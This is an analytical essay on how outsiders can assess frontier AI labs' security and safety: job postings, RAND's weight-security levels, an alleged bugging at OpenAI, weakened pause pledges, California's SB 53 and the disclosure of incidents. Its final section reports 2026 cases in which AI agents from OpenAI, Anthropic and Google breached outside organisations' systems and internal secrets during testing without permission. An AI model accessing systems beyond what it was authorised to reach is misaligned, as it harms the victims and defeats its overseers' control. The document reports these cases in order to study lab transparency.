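OpenAI's job posting for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* concerns employees who abuse their access or steal intellectual property. OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience and offers $266,000 to $385,000. The engineer will write rules that detect suspicious behaviour and help legal and HR with investigations. OpenAI refers to its "most sensitive assets" but doesn't name model weights.

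A third posting, OpenAI's *Corporate Security Senior Manager*, was online by October 2025. The company wanted someone to run its technical surveillance countermeasures, the search for hidden microphones and similar devices. Candidates needed ten years of experience leading physical security technology programmes and a current or past government security clearance. The role was to "build and lead" the countermeasures programme but also to "lead and scale" it, so it is unclear whether the programme already existed.

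None of the three postings gives a reporting line. Another posting, OpenAI's *Corporate Security Operations Manager, London*, does. The manager reports to the company's security manager for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But that job is about running an office safely, so the reporting line doesn't show whether security staff can overrule researchers.

Postings can still fill gaps in the scorecards. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for an insider-threat programme at the end of 2024 and found that only Anthropic had indicated it had one, but by mid-December OpenAI was advertising for an *Insider Risk Investigator*. Diken's *Sızıntıdan kaygılanan OpenAI’dan dedektif ilanı*, a Turkish news story, had described a similar advertisement by February 2024 and linked it to unease about leaks inside the company. An advertisement is weaker evidence than a description of a working programme,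 and a lab may advertise because it is careful or because it has just had a leak.

A security job may also have little to do with protecting models. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Partner, Marketing*, a job in the security department, involves keeping product launches and partnerships secret. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* helps staff get clearances for classified government work.

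A job posting may not mean that there is a current vacancy. Thinking Machines Lab describes *Software Engineer, Security* as an "evergreen role", which it keeps open to collect applications. A posting can also reveal a weakness. Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* seeks an engineer to build the company's application security "from the ground up", which suggests that it had little before. The same advertisement could come from a new lab or from one that had neglected security for years.

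### RAND's five security levels

To judge whether a security job matters for model weights, an outsider needs to know what good protection would involve. The research organisation RAND tried to describe this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system could probably stop. Each level also requires all the measures from the levels below. The last column of the table gives the most an outsider could normally see.

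| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data centres | The name of the cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties | The bounty's terms |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, an insider-threat programme, routine sweeps for devices | Job postings |
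| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving it, compliance with the US government's FedRAMP High standard | A government approval |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material | Perhaps specialised buildings |

One of these signs isn't enough to show that a lab has reached that level. RAND calls its lists rough benchmarks rather than a complete standard, and warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab could have guards, a bug bounty and an insider-threat team, and still have its weights stolen from a second copy on a poorly protected server.

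The measures that RAND considers critical against insiders are among the hardest to see from outside a lab. RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights and making them work through software that lets them use a model without copying it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. A lab's job postings could be the same whether 20 people had access or 2,000.

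The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of requirements for that level, covering staff, suppliers, buildings and networks. It is version 0.1 and includes an appendix of open questions, so no lab can yet claim to meet a settled SL5 standard.

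### Certificates, bug bounties and security chiefs

Companies also advertise their security in other ways. The table shows what each signal covers and who, if anyone, checks it.

| Signal | What it covers | Who checks it | Does it cover model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A company's controls over a particular service, often one that holds customer data | An accounting firm that the company pays | Only if the company includes the systems that hold them |
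| ISO 27001 certificate | How a company manages risks to its information | A certification body that the company pays | Only if the certificate's scope includes those systems |
| FedRAMP approval | A cloud service that federal agencies want to use | An assessor and US officials | For that service, but not necessarily for research systems |
| Bug bounty | Whatever the company invites people to attack | Outside hackers | Depends on the terms |
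| Named security chief | Who is responsible for security | Nobody outside the company | Depends on the job |
| Phone restrictions | What people can carry into an office | Usually nobody outside the company | Only indirectly |

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 help business customers judge whether a supplier will protect their data. Independent auditors do the checks, but the company decides what they cover, and the public usually sees a badge or certificate rather than the full findings. OpenAI's job posting for a *Senior Technical Program Manager* includes "global compliance standards" alongside the protection of sensitive data, in a passage about products with millions of users. SSI has no such customers, so it has less reason to get a certificate even if its security is excellent.

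A bug bounty pays outsiders to report faults. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's programme at the end of 2024 was invitation-only and covered safety problems in its models, including universal jailbreaks (general methods of getting past a model's safeguards). A jailbreak can make a model give a forbidden answer, but it doesn't let anyone copy the model's weights. The bounty was therefore good evidence that Anthropic wanted its safeguards tested, but little evidence about its defences against theft. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero for bounties. This is more surprising than their silence about how they protect weights, because a bounty works better when more people know about it.

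A named security chief at least gives outsiders someone to question, and SSI's website doesn't name one. RAND's acknowledgements include Jason Clinton, who was Anthropic's chief information security officer, so he was discussing the theft of weights with outside researchers. But at SL4, RAND calls for a security team with the power to refuse to compromise on security, and a job title doesn't show whether its holder has that power.

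### SSI's signal-blocking cage

SSI's best-known security measure is a cage for job candidates' phones, although according to JNS the evidence for it is one person's account. A candidate without a phone can't easily record an interview or photograph a whiteboard. Candidates presumably have no access to SSI's model weights, so the rule mainly protects the company's ideas.

A lab can protect a model's weights more easily than the ideas behind it. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. If they take up 2 terabytes and the lab limits data leaving its servers to 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which would give the lab time to notice. A researcher could explain the model's main idea over lunch. Weights are also easier to secure because a lab can keep them on a few servers, while its ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

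Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues therefore extended RAND's framework in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), adding five separate levels for protecting ideas. They write that a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Level 4 for ideas includes rules against outside devices in secure research areas and shielding against radio signals. SSI's cage resembles these measures, but level 4 also requires isolated networks, strict travel rules and cryptographic barriers between research projects. The reported rule applies to candidates, and there is no public evidence of whether SSI's employees, who know far more, can keep their phones.

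The cage shows that SSI values secrecy, but it is very weak evidence that SSI's model weights are secure. SSI would have a reason to guard its weights as well as its ideas, because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to create it. But a lab that buys a cage to protect its conversations might still give too many researchers access to its servers.

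### When there is no posting

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has an "Apply" link on its website but no list of jobs. Fast AI Jobs' *Safe Superintelligence jobs, careers, and hiring context* showed no open roles in June 2026. Sites like this can miss real openings and list jobs that aren't at the company. ResumeGeni lists 18 jobs at SSI, but one involves supporting FME Flow, a product of an unrelated company, Safe Software.

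SSI has recruited in Israel through friends, and it could fill a security job the same way. A small lab also needs few security staff. If it hires one security engineer every two years and advertises for six weeks, someone who checks its website on a random day has about a 6% chance of seeing the posting. The lab could also give security work to an engineer it already employs or pay a contractor.

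Cloud providers also handle some of a lab's security. A lab that rents computers from a large provider gets guarded buildings and maintained hardware without hiring its own guards, and RAND notes that organisations get various protections just by using modern cloud services. But the provider can't decide which of the lab's employees should have access to the weights, or stop an authorised researcher from copying them to a laptop. The lack of a posting at SSI is therefore weak evidence that it lacks security staff, and renting from a good provider would be only slightly better evidence that its weights are safe.

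### The listening device at OpenAI

In October 2026 outsiders learned how one of the jobs OpenAI had advertised worked in practice. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that on 30 September a team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recording device in a San Francisco conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined its product team in July 2025.

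The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They allege he had no permission to enter the conference room, and that security staff found a similar device in a bag he left elsewhere on 5 October. His lawyer says he will fight the charges, according to Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*.

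If the allegations are true, they confirm that leading labs face a threat from their own staff, and that an insider may want conversations rather than model weights. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The device may not have been expensive. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* identifies it as a small hobbyist circuit board with a microphone, although OpenAI called it sophisticated because of its encryption and data transfer method. None of these reports identifies anyone who paid or directed Alfozan, and his Saudi nationality isn't evidence that a government did.

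The case is fairly good evidence about OpenAI's sweeps. The company believes the device had been there for only two days. From the 2025 posting for a head of surveillance countermeasures, an outsider could tell that OpenAI wanted a team for this work, but not whether it had hired one or how often the team searched. The discovery shows that a team existed and could find a device designed to avoid detection. It doesn't show what share of devices the team finds, because nobody can count the ones it has missed. thezvi made the same point by asking how many more spies there might be.

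There is less evidence that OpenAI's monitoring of its staff worked. Prosecutors say that before 28 September Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and the locations of executives, and that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery. No public account mentions an alarm at the time, though OpenAI might have reasons not to disclose one. In late September, OpenAI was still advertising for an engineer to detect this kind of behaviour. OpenAI says it reduced Alfozan's access gradually and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, so the nine days between the discovery and the arrest don't show that it was slow to respond.

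SSI's rule about candidates' phones would not have prevented any of this, because the accused had worked at OpenAI for more than a year and the device he allegedly planted was not a phone.

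## What does a published safety policy, or its absence, show?

In a safety policy, a lab names the risks it tests for and says what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Five of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published a policy by June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute urged the other four to publish a full one. SSI hasn't published one either.

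### What a safety policy contains

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is one of the more detailed published safety policies. The table lists its main parts and what an outsider can check about each.

| Part | Anthropic's version | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, AI that automates research | Whether the list leaves out a risk that other labs include |
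| Thresholds | The ability that would make each risk serious | How precise the wording is, but not how close an unreleased model has come |
| Tests | Results in a public Risk Report every three to six months | Whether the report appears on time, and some results for public models |
| Safeguards | Filters, limits on access, monitoring, protection of model weights | Whether the filters on public models work, but little about the rest |
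| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Who has authority on paper, but not how they use it |

Thresholds can be hard to apply. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if AI progress reaches at least double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

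An outsider can't do this calculation without knowing how good the lab's unreleased models are and how much of their improvement came from automation rather than extra staff or chips. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July 2026. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant.

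This definition also affects when Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report. A review is required only if the report covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

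Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board and the trust hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for accepting the risks relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create.

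Outsiders can find weaknesses in such arrangements by reading them. The Future of Life Institute's experts objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent, and they found no procedure at xAI that links a crossed threshold to a release decision. Good arrangements are harder to assess from outside because staff may not follow them. For example, the test of GPT-4 in India reportedly went ahead without approval from Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board.

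A lab can make its own reports more credible by giving people the means to contradict them. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who would know if the public version was misleading. It also promises to disclose each redaction and to pay for a roughly annual outside review, which covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether those procedures made anyone safer.

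On a page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) also reports four of its own shortfalls from the first year, all of which it considered minor. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the second problem on their own. Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

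Anthropic also grades itself on public goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Readers can check the original wording and deadline, but they have to rely on Anthropic's comparison of the internal method with the bug bounty.

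### How Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone.

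In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited RAND's conclusion that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible.

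Anthropic also argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument has some force, but any lab can make it, including a careless one that never intended to pause.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. The first applies if it has, or will soon have, a model beyond the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise lapses if it loses its lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own precautions are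 at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if several labs are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and secretive labs make this harder. If SSI had a comparable model and still published nothing about its safeguards, Anthropic would struggle to have strong evidence about every competitor.

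To reduce this uncertainty, OpenAI has proposed common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a first step, it has published its own progress on this measure. If other labs did the same, outsiders could compare the models' capabilities but would still need evidence about each lab's safeguards.

One argument for the rewrite is that an honest, weaker promise may be better evidence than a strong one the company expects to break. Anthropic writes that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, which outsiders might not have noticed. The rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports, which give readers more information about Anthropic's reasoning. But under the old promise, readers had a fairly simple test of whether the company had kept its word. Under the new policy, Anthropic could go ahead with a model it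 considers dangerous without breaking any promise, if it explained its reasons and got the necessary approvals.

A policy sets out the least a lab promises to do, and Anthropic did more than its weaker promise required later that year. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week training delay as proactive, rather than a response to a particular risk. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, so its new shareholders could have objected to the cost.

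### Other companies' pledges

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited competitors' behaviour. The institute's reviewers thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about their judgment of how serious the changes were. But readers can check the changes in wording themselves wherever the old and new policies are both public. Anthropic keeps its earlier versions online and provides marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions.

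Such comparisons can reveal changes that few people noticed at the time. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its third security level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and activated that level's safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risks the level was meant to address. That may be right, but a lab about to miss its own standard would also have had a reason to narrow it.

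The date of a safety policy matters. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it only promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so an outsider who relies on a commitment may get no warning before it is dropped.

### What SSI has published on safety

SSI's published position on safety is a few sentences on its website. SSI describes safety and capabilities as "technical problems to be solved through revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" and writes that keeping safety ahead will allow it to "scale in peace". Singh found the promise to keep safety ahead on the website in October 2026, so SSI had apparently not replaced it with anything more detailed after Nvidia's investment.

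SSI's promise has no equivalent to any of the five parts of Anthropic's policy. It doesn't name a specific risk, threshold, test or safeguard, or the person who would decide whether safety had fallen behind. It is stricter than Anthropic's in one way, because it makes no exception for competitors. But without a published measure, nobody outside SSI could show that the company had broken its promise.

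Sutskever made a more testable promise in 2024, when he told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that it "will not do anything else up until then" (quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). Outsiders would notice if SSI released a lesser product first. But the promise didn't cover internal deployment, and by late 2025 Sutskever had accepted that release would be gradual.

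His interviews are the other source. 机器之心 noted in August 2026 that for a long time a few of them had served as SSI's only real product description. Globes summarises his aim as a language model "with a conscience and a margin of safety" that would be aware of dangers to its users and behave cautiously towards them. This gives some idea of what SSI wants to build, but not of how it would know if it had failed.

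### Is silence bad news?

Economists have an argument for treating silence as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know their product's quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie successfully. Sellers with good news disclose it, so buyers conclude that silent sellers have bad news.

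Suppose five labs have safety practices worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and each wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. If no lab discloses its score, outsiders assume each has the average of 3 points, so the labs with 4 and 5 points gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining labs is then 2, so the lab with 3 points also discloses. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the lab with 2 points discloses as well. Only the worst lab is still silent, and outsiders can infer that its score is 1.

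This reasoning holds only if disclosure has few downsides and outsiders can verify the claims and know that the lab has something to disclose. A lab without a product only partly meets these conditions.

**Disclosure must have little downside.** If it sets each lab back the equivalent of 1.2 points, the labs with 4 and 5 points still disclose, but the lab with 3 does not. Disclosing would leave it with 1.8 points, whereas outsiders credit the silent labs with an average of 2. The silent labs then include a middling one as well as the two worst.

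Publishing a short safety policy would have little downside for SSI. Naming the person who can stop a training run, for example, would reveal nothing about the company's research. Detailed thresholds are more sensitive because competitors might infer from them which abilities SSI expects its models to have, and writing them would take a noticeable share of staff time at a company of about 50 people. SSI also has less to gain from publishing than a company with customers. Even a small drawback may be enough to keep a lab from publishing if it doesn't need the public's good opinion.

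**The economists' argument requires that outsiders can verify the claims.** A careless lab could copy the text of Anthropic's policy in an afternoon. When a company has public models, outsiders can at least test its filters and compare its policy with the safety reports it publishes at each release. They can do neither with SSI, which has no public models. If careless labs can publish policies as convincing as those of careful labs, whether a lab publishes one is only weak evidence of how careful it is. The argument would apply better if outsiders reviewed labs' claims or the law penalized false ones.

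**The audience must know that the lab has something to disclose.** Every lab has some way of making decisions, even if it is only the chief executive's judgement, so SSI could describe its own. But a lab whose models are still weak may have no dangerous test results to report and no need yet for elaborate safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether SSI is such a lab or has a powerful model it won't discuss. Weak models will become a less plausible explanation for its silence once SSI has the tenfold increase in compute that it and Nvidia have announced.

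Invented figures can show how much these differences matter. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is careful, and that labs publish safety policies at the rates in the first two rows.

| | Labs with products | Secretive labs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labs that publish a policy | 95% | 30% |
| Careless labs that publish a policy | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that a silent lab is careful | 9% | 44% |
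| Chance that a lab with a policy is careful | 66% | 75% |

Among 100 careful and 100 careless labs with products, 5 careful and 50 careless ones would publish no safety policy, so the chance that a lab without one is careful is 5/55, or about 9%. Among the same numbers of secretive labs, 70 careful and 90 careless ones would publish none, so the chance is 70/160, or about 44%. SSI's lack of a policy should therefore lower an outsider's opinion of it only slightly. If SSI did publish one, that would be better evidence of care than a policy from a lab with products, because secretive labs so rarely publish them.

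One objection to the second column is that it takes secrecy as given, when SSI chose to be secretive and that choice may itself be evidence of how careful the lab is. If 20% of careful labs and 40% of careless ones choose secrecy, an outsider should put the chance that a secretive lab is careful at 33% before looking for a policy and 28% after finding none. But a careful lab might also choose secrecy to avoid helping others build dangerous systems. If the two rates were reversed, the chance after finding no policy would be 61%. In this example, the outsider's beliefs about why labs become secretive therefore affect the estimate more than the missing policy does.

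The first column may also be too harsh on some real companies. Three of the four companies in the AI Safety Index without a full policy (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) are Chinese and operate under different rules. The fourth, Mistral, told Axios that businesses using its openly available models can build in the safety controls they need. A company's reasons for not publishing a policy can therefore have little to do with how careful it is, although Mistral's explanation doesn't cover risks from its internal use of its models.

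### What the law makes labs publish

Laws now require some labs to publish a safety policy. For those labs, having a published policy is much weaker evidence that they are careful, so outsiders have to look at its content.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Acheson and Epstein, 2025, *California SB 53*). It was the first comprehensive American law on the safety and transparency of advanced AI models (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*). It requires large developers to publish a safety policy, which it calls a frontier AI framework. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the policy must cover, among other topics, how the developer protects unreleased model weights and governs internal use of its models. These are among the practices that leave the fewest external traces.

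New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, has thresholds similar to California's. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The table gives the thresholds for the main safety duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
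| Annual revenue | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No threshold |
| Does the lab have to release a model? | Not for the safety policy, but a transparency report is due at release | Largely as in California | Yes, the duties apply to models placed on the EU market |

In Europe, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider has to assess and reduce that risk, but much of the evidence goes to the European Commission rather than the public.

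Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* explains that SB 53 requires large developers to write their own safety framework and follow it, and that they risk penalties if they break it or fail to publish the required documents. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety, and the risk of penalties gives labs a reason to avoid precise promises. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so a company could weaken a promise to pause without breaking the law. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so readers have to check which document contains a binding promise.

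California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum annual revenue at which a company counts as large. They also removed a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally. Developers instead send the state confidential summaries.

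### Complaints against OpenAI and SpaceXAI

Watchdogs can still compare what a company has published with what the law requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman had described it as OpenAI's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its policy. Fortune (2026) noted that the commitments were by then legally binding in California. OpenAI denied that it had broken the law.

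The group made a simpler complaint against SpaceXAI in July, arguing that the company may have broken SB 53 by releasing its model Grok 4.5 without a transparency report, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The newsletter doesn't include a reply from SpaceXAI, and the complaint is not a legal finding. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

Outsiders can investigate a missing report fairly easily when a model's release sets a deadline for it. After Grok 4.5 was released, for example, anyone could look for the report on the company's website. A lab that never releases a model has no such deadline. It's harder to show that a company broke a promise about testing, as the Midas Project claimed OpenAI did, because the company holds most of the evidence.

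SpaceXAI has also challenged compulsory disclosure in court. In December 2025, when it was still called xAI, it sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to describe their training data. PPC Land reports that the company considers the law an attack on its trade secrets and a violation of free speech. A win would not automatically strike down SB 53. But a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, warned in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a victory could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency", though he thought such an outcome unlikely.

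### Would SSI be covered?

SSI has an office in California, but the state's law almost certainly doesn't require it to publish a safety policy. 机器之心 described it as having no revenue when it raised $2 billion in 2025, and it has no known product to sell. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, but the law's $500 million threshold applies to revenue, not investment. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control SSI or that SSI controls. Nvidia has invested in SSI, but its revenue would probably count only if that investment gave it control.

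Whether SSI has crossed the compute threshold is less clear. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its theoretical peak. At an average of 40% of that speed during training, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. SSI has not disclosed how many chips it has. Until the Nvidia deal, it relied mainly on Google's AI chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. A tenfold increase in compute could let SSI reach the threshold even if it is well below it now.

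A lab above the compute threshold has some duties in California even if it has no revenue. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It also can't forbid certain employees from disclosing serious dangers. These rules could help officials learn about an accident at SSI, but they wouldn't require SSI to tell the public how it tries to prevent one.

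If SSI released a model above the threshold, it would have to publish a short transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Only large developers have to include the results of their risk assessments. A private test might not count as a release, because the law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model. If the investor Martin Casado did try an SSI model above the threshold in August 2026, whether SSI had to publish a report would depend on the purpose of his access.

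SSI would probably not be subject to New York's main duties because it lacks the revenue. The EU has no revenue threshold and a much lower compute threshold, so SSI is more likely to have trained a model that passes it. But the AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be before release. It is unclear whether that duty would apply to a lab like SSI while it has no definite plans to offer the model in Europe.

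Some AI companies want the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Scripps News reports that he wants stronger risk assessments for models that major labs use internally, and compulsory testing by government agencies or other independent organisations. Rules like these would apply to SSI only if legislators defined a major lab by its compute or funding rather than its revenue.

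## When do safety failures become visible?

The public hears about only some safety failures, mainly those that affect someone outside the lab. These failures show what happened when a lab needed its safeguards to work, which outsiders can't learn from the promises in its safety policy. But because other failures stay hidden, an outsider who ranks labs by their known failures can misjudge which lab to trust.

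### Five failures and their delays

The table covers five failures at three large labs. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems without permission.

| Case | Date of the event | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it |
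|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messaging | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | Two unnamed people, through The New York Times |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack) and 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
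| Breaches of three companies by Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | 19 June 2026 (Australian time) | By 12 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | The Australian government |

A long delay can come from slow detection or slow disclosure. Anthropic took roughly three months to find its earliest breach but told the public six days later. Google knew about its breaches for about seven weeks before it confirmed them. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least six weeks before the Australian government announced it. It knew about the 2023 intrusion for about 15 months before the press reported it.

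### Who noticed?

Hugging Face is the only victim in these cases known to have detected the intruder on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

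OpenAI didn't know either. The next day it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff who investigated found Hugging Face login credentials among the files their agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July, in a post whose title described the two companies as partnering to "address security incident during model evaluation".

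The truth would probably have come out anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. But the other disclosures of 2026 might not have followed. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records two days later. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, the Israeli startup that had helped run the tests, what it had found. Irregular notified other labs before the end of the month, so Google may have learned of its breaches because of Anthropic's search. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its old records that summer. Hugging Face's good detection may therefore have led, directly or indirectly, to all four disclosures.

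Most of the other victims seem to have noticed nothing. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations its models had breached, and neither had detected the activity. The Australian government hadn't either. Public accounts don't indicate whether Google's three victims had. A failure is more likely to become public when it affects an outsider, but often because the lab has someone to notify rather than because the victim reports it.

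Failures that affect nobody outside the lab are harder to find. The 2023 intrusion had no outside victim and took the longest to emerge. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this in its report on the attack, but might have had little reason to if Hugging Face had not been involved. An arrest can also expose an internal failure, as with the listening device at OpenAI, but few safety failures are crimes by an employee.

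### What the disclosures revealed about ordinary practice

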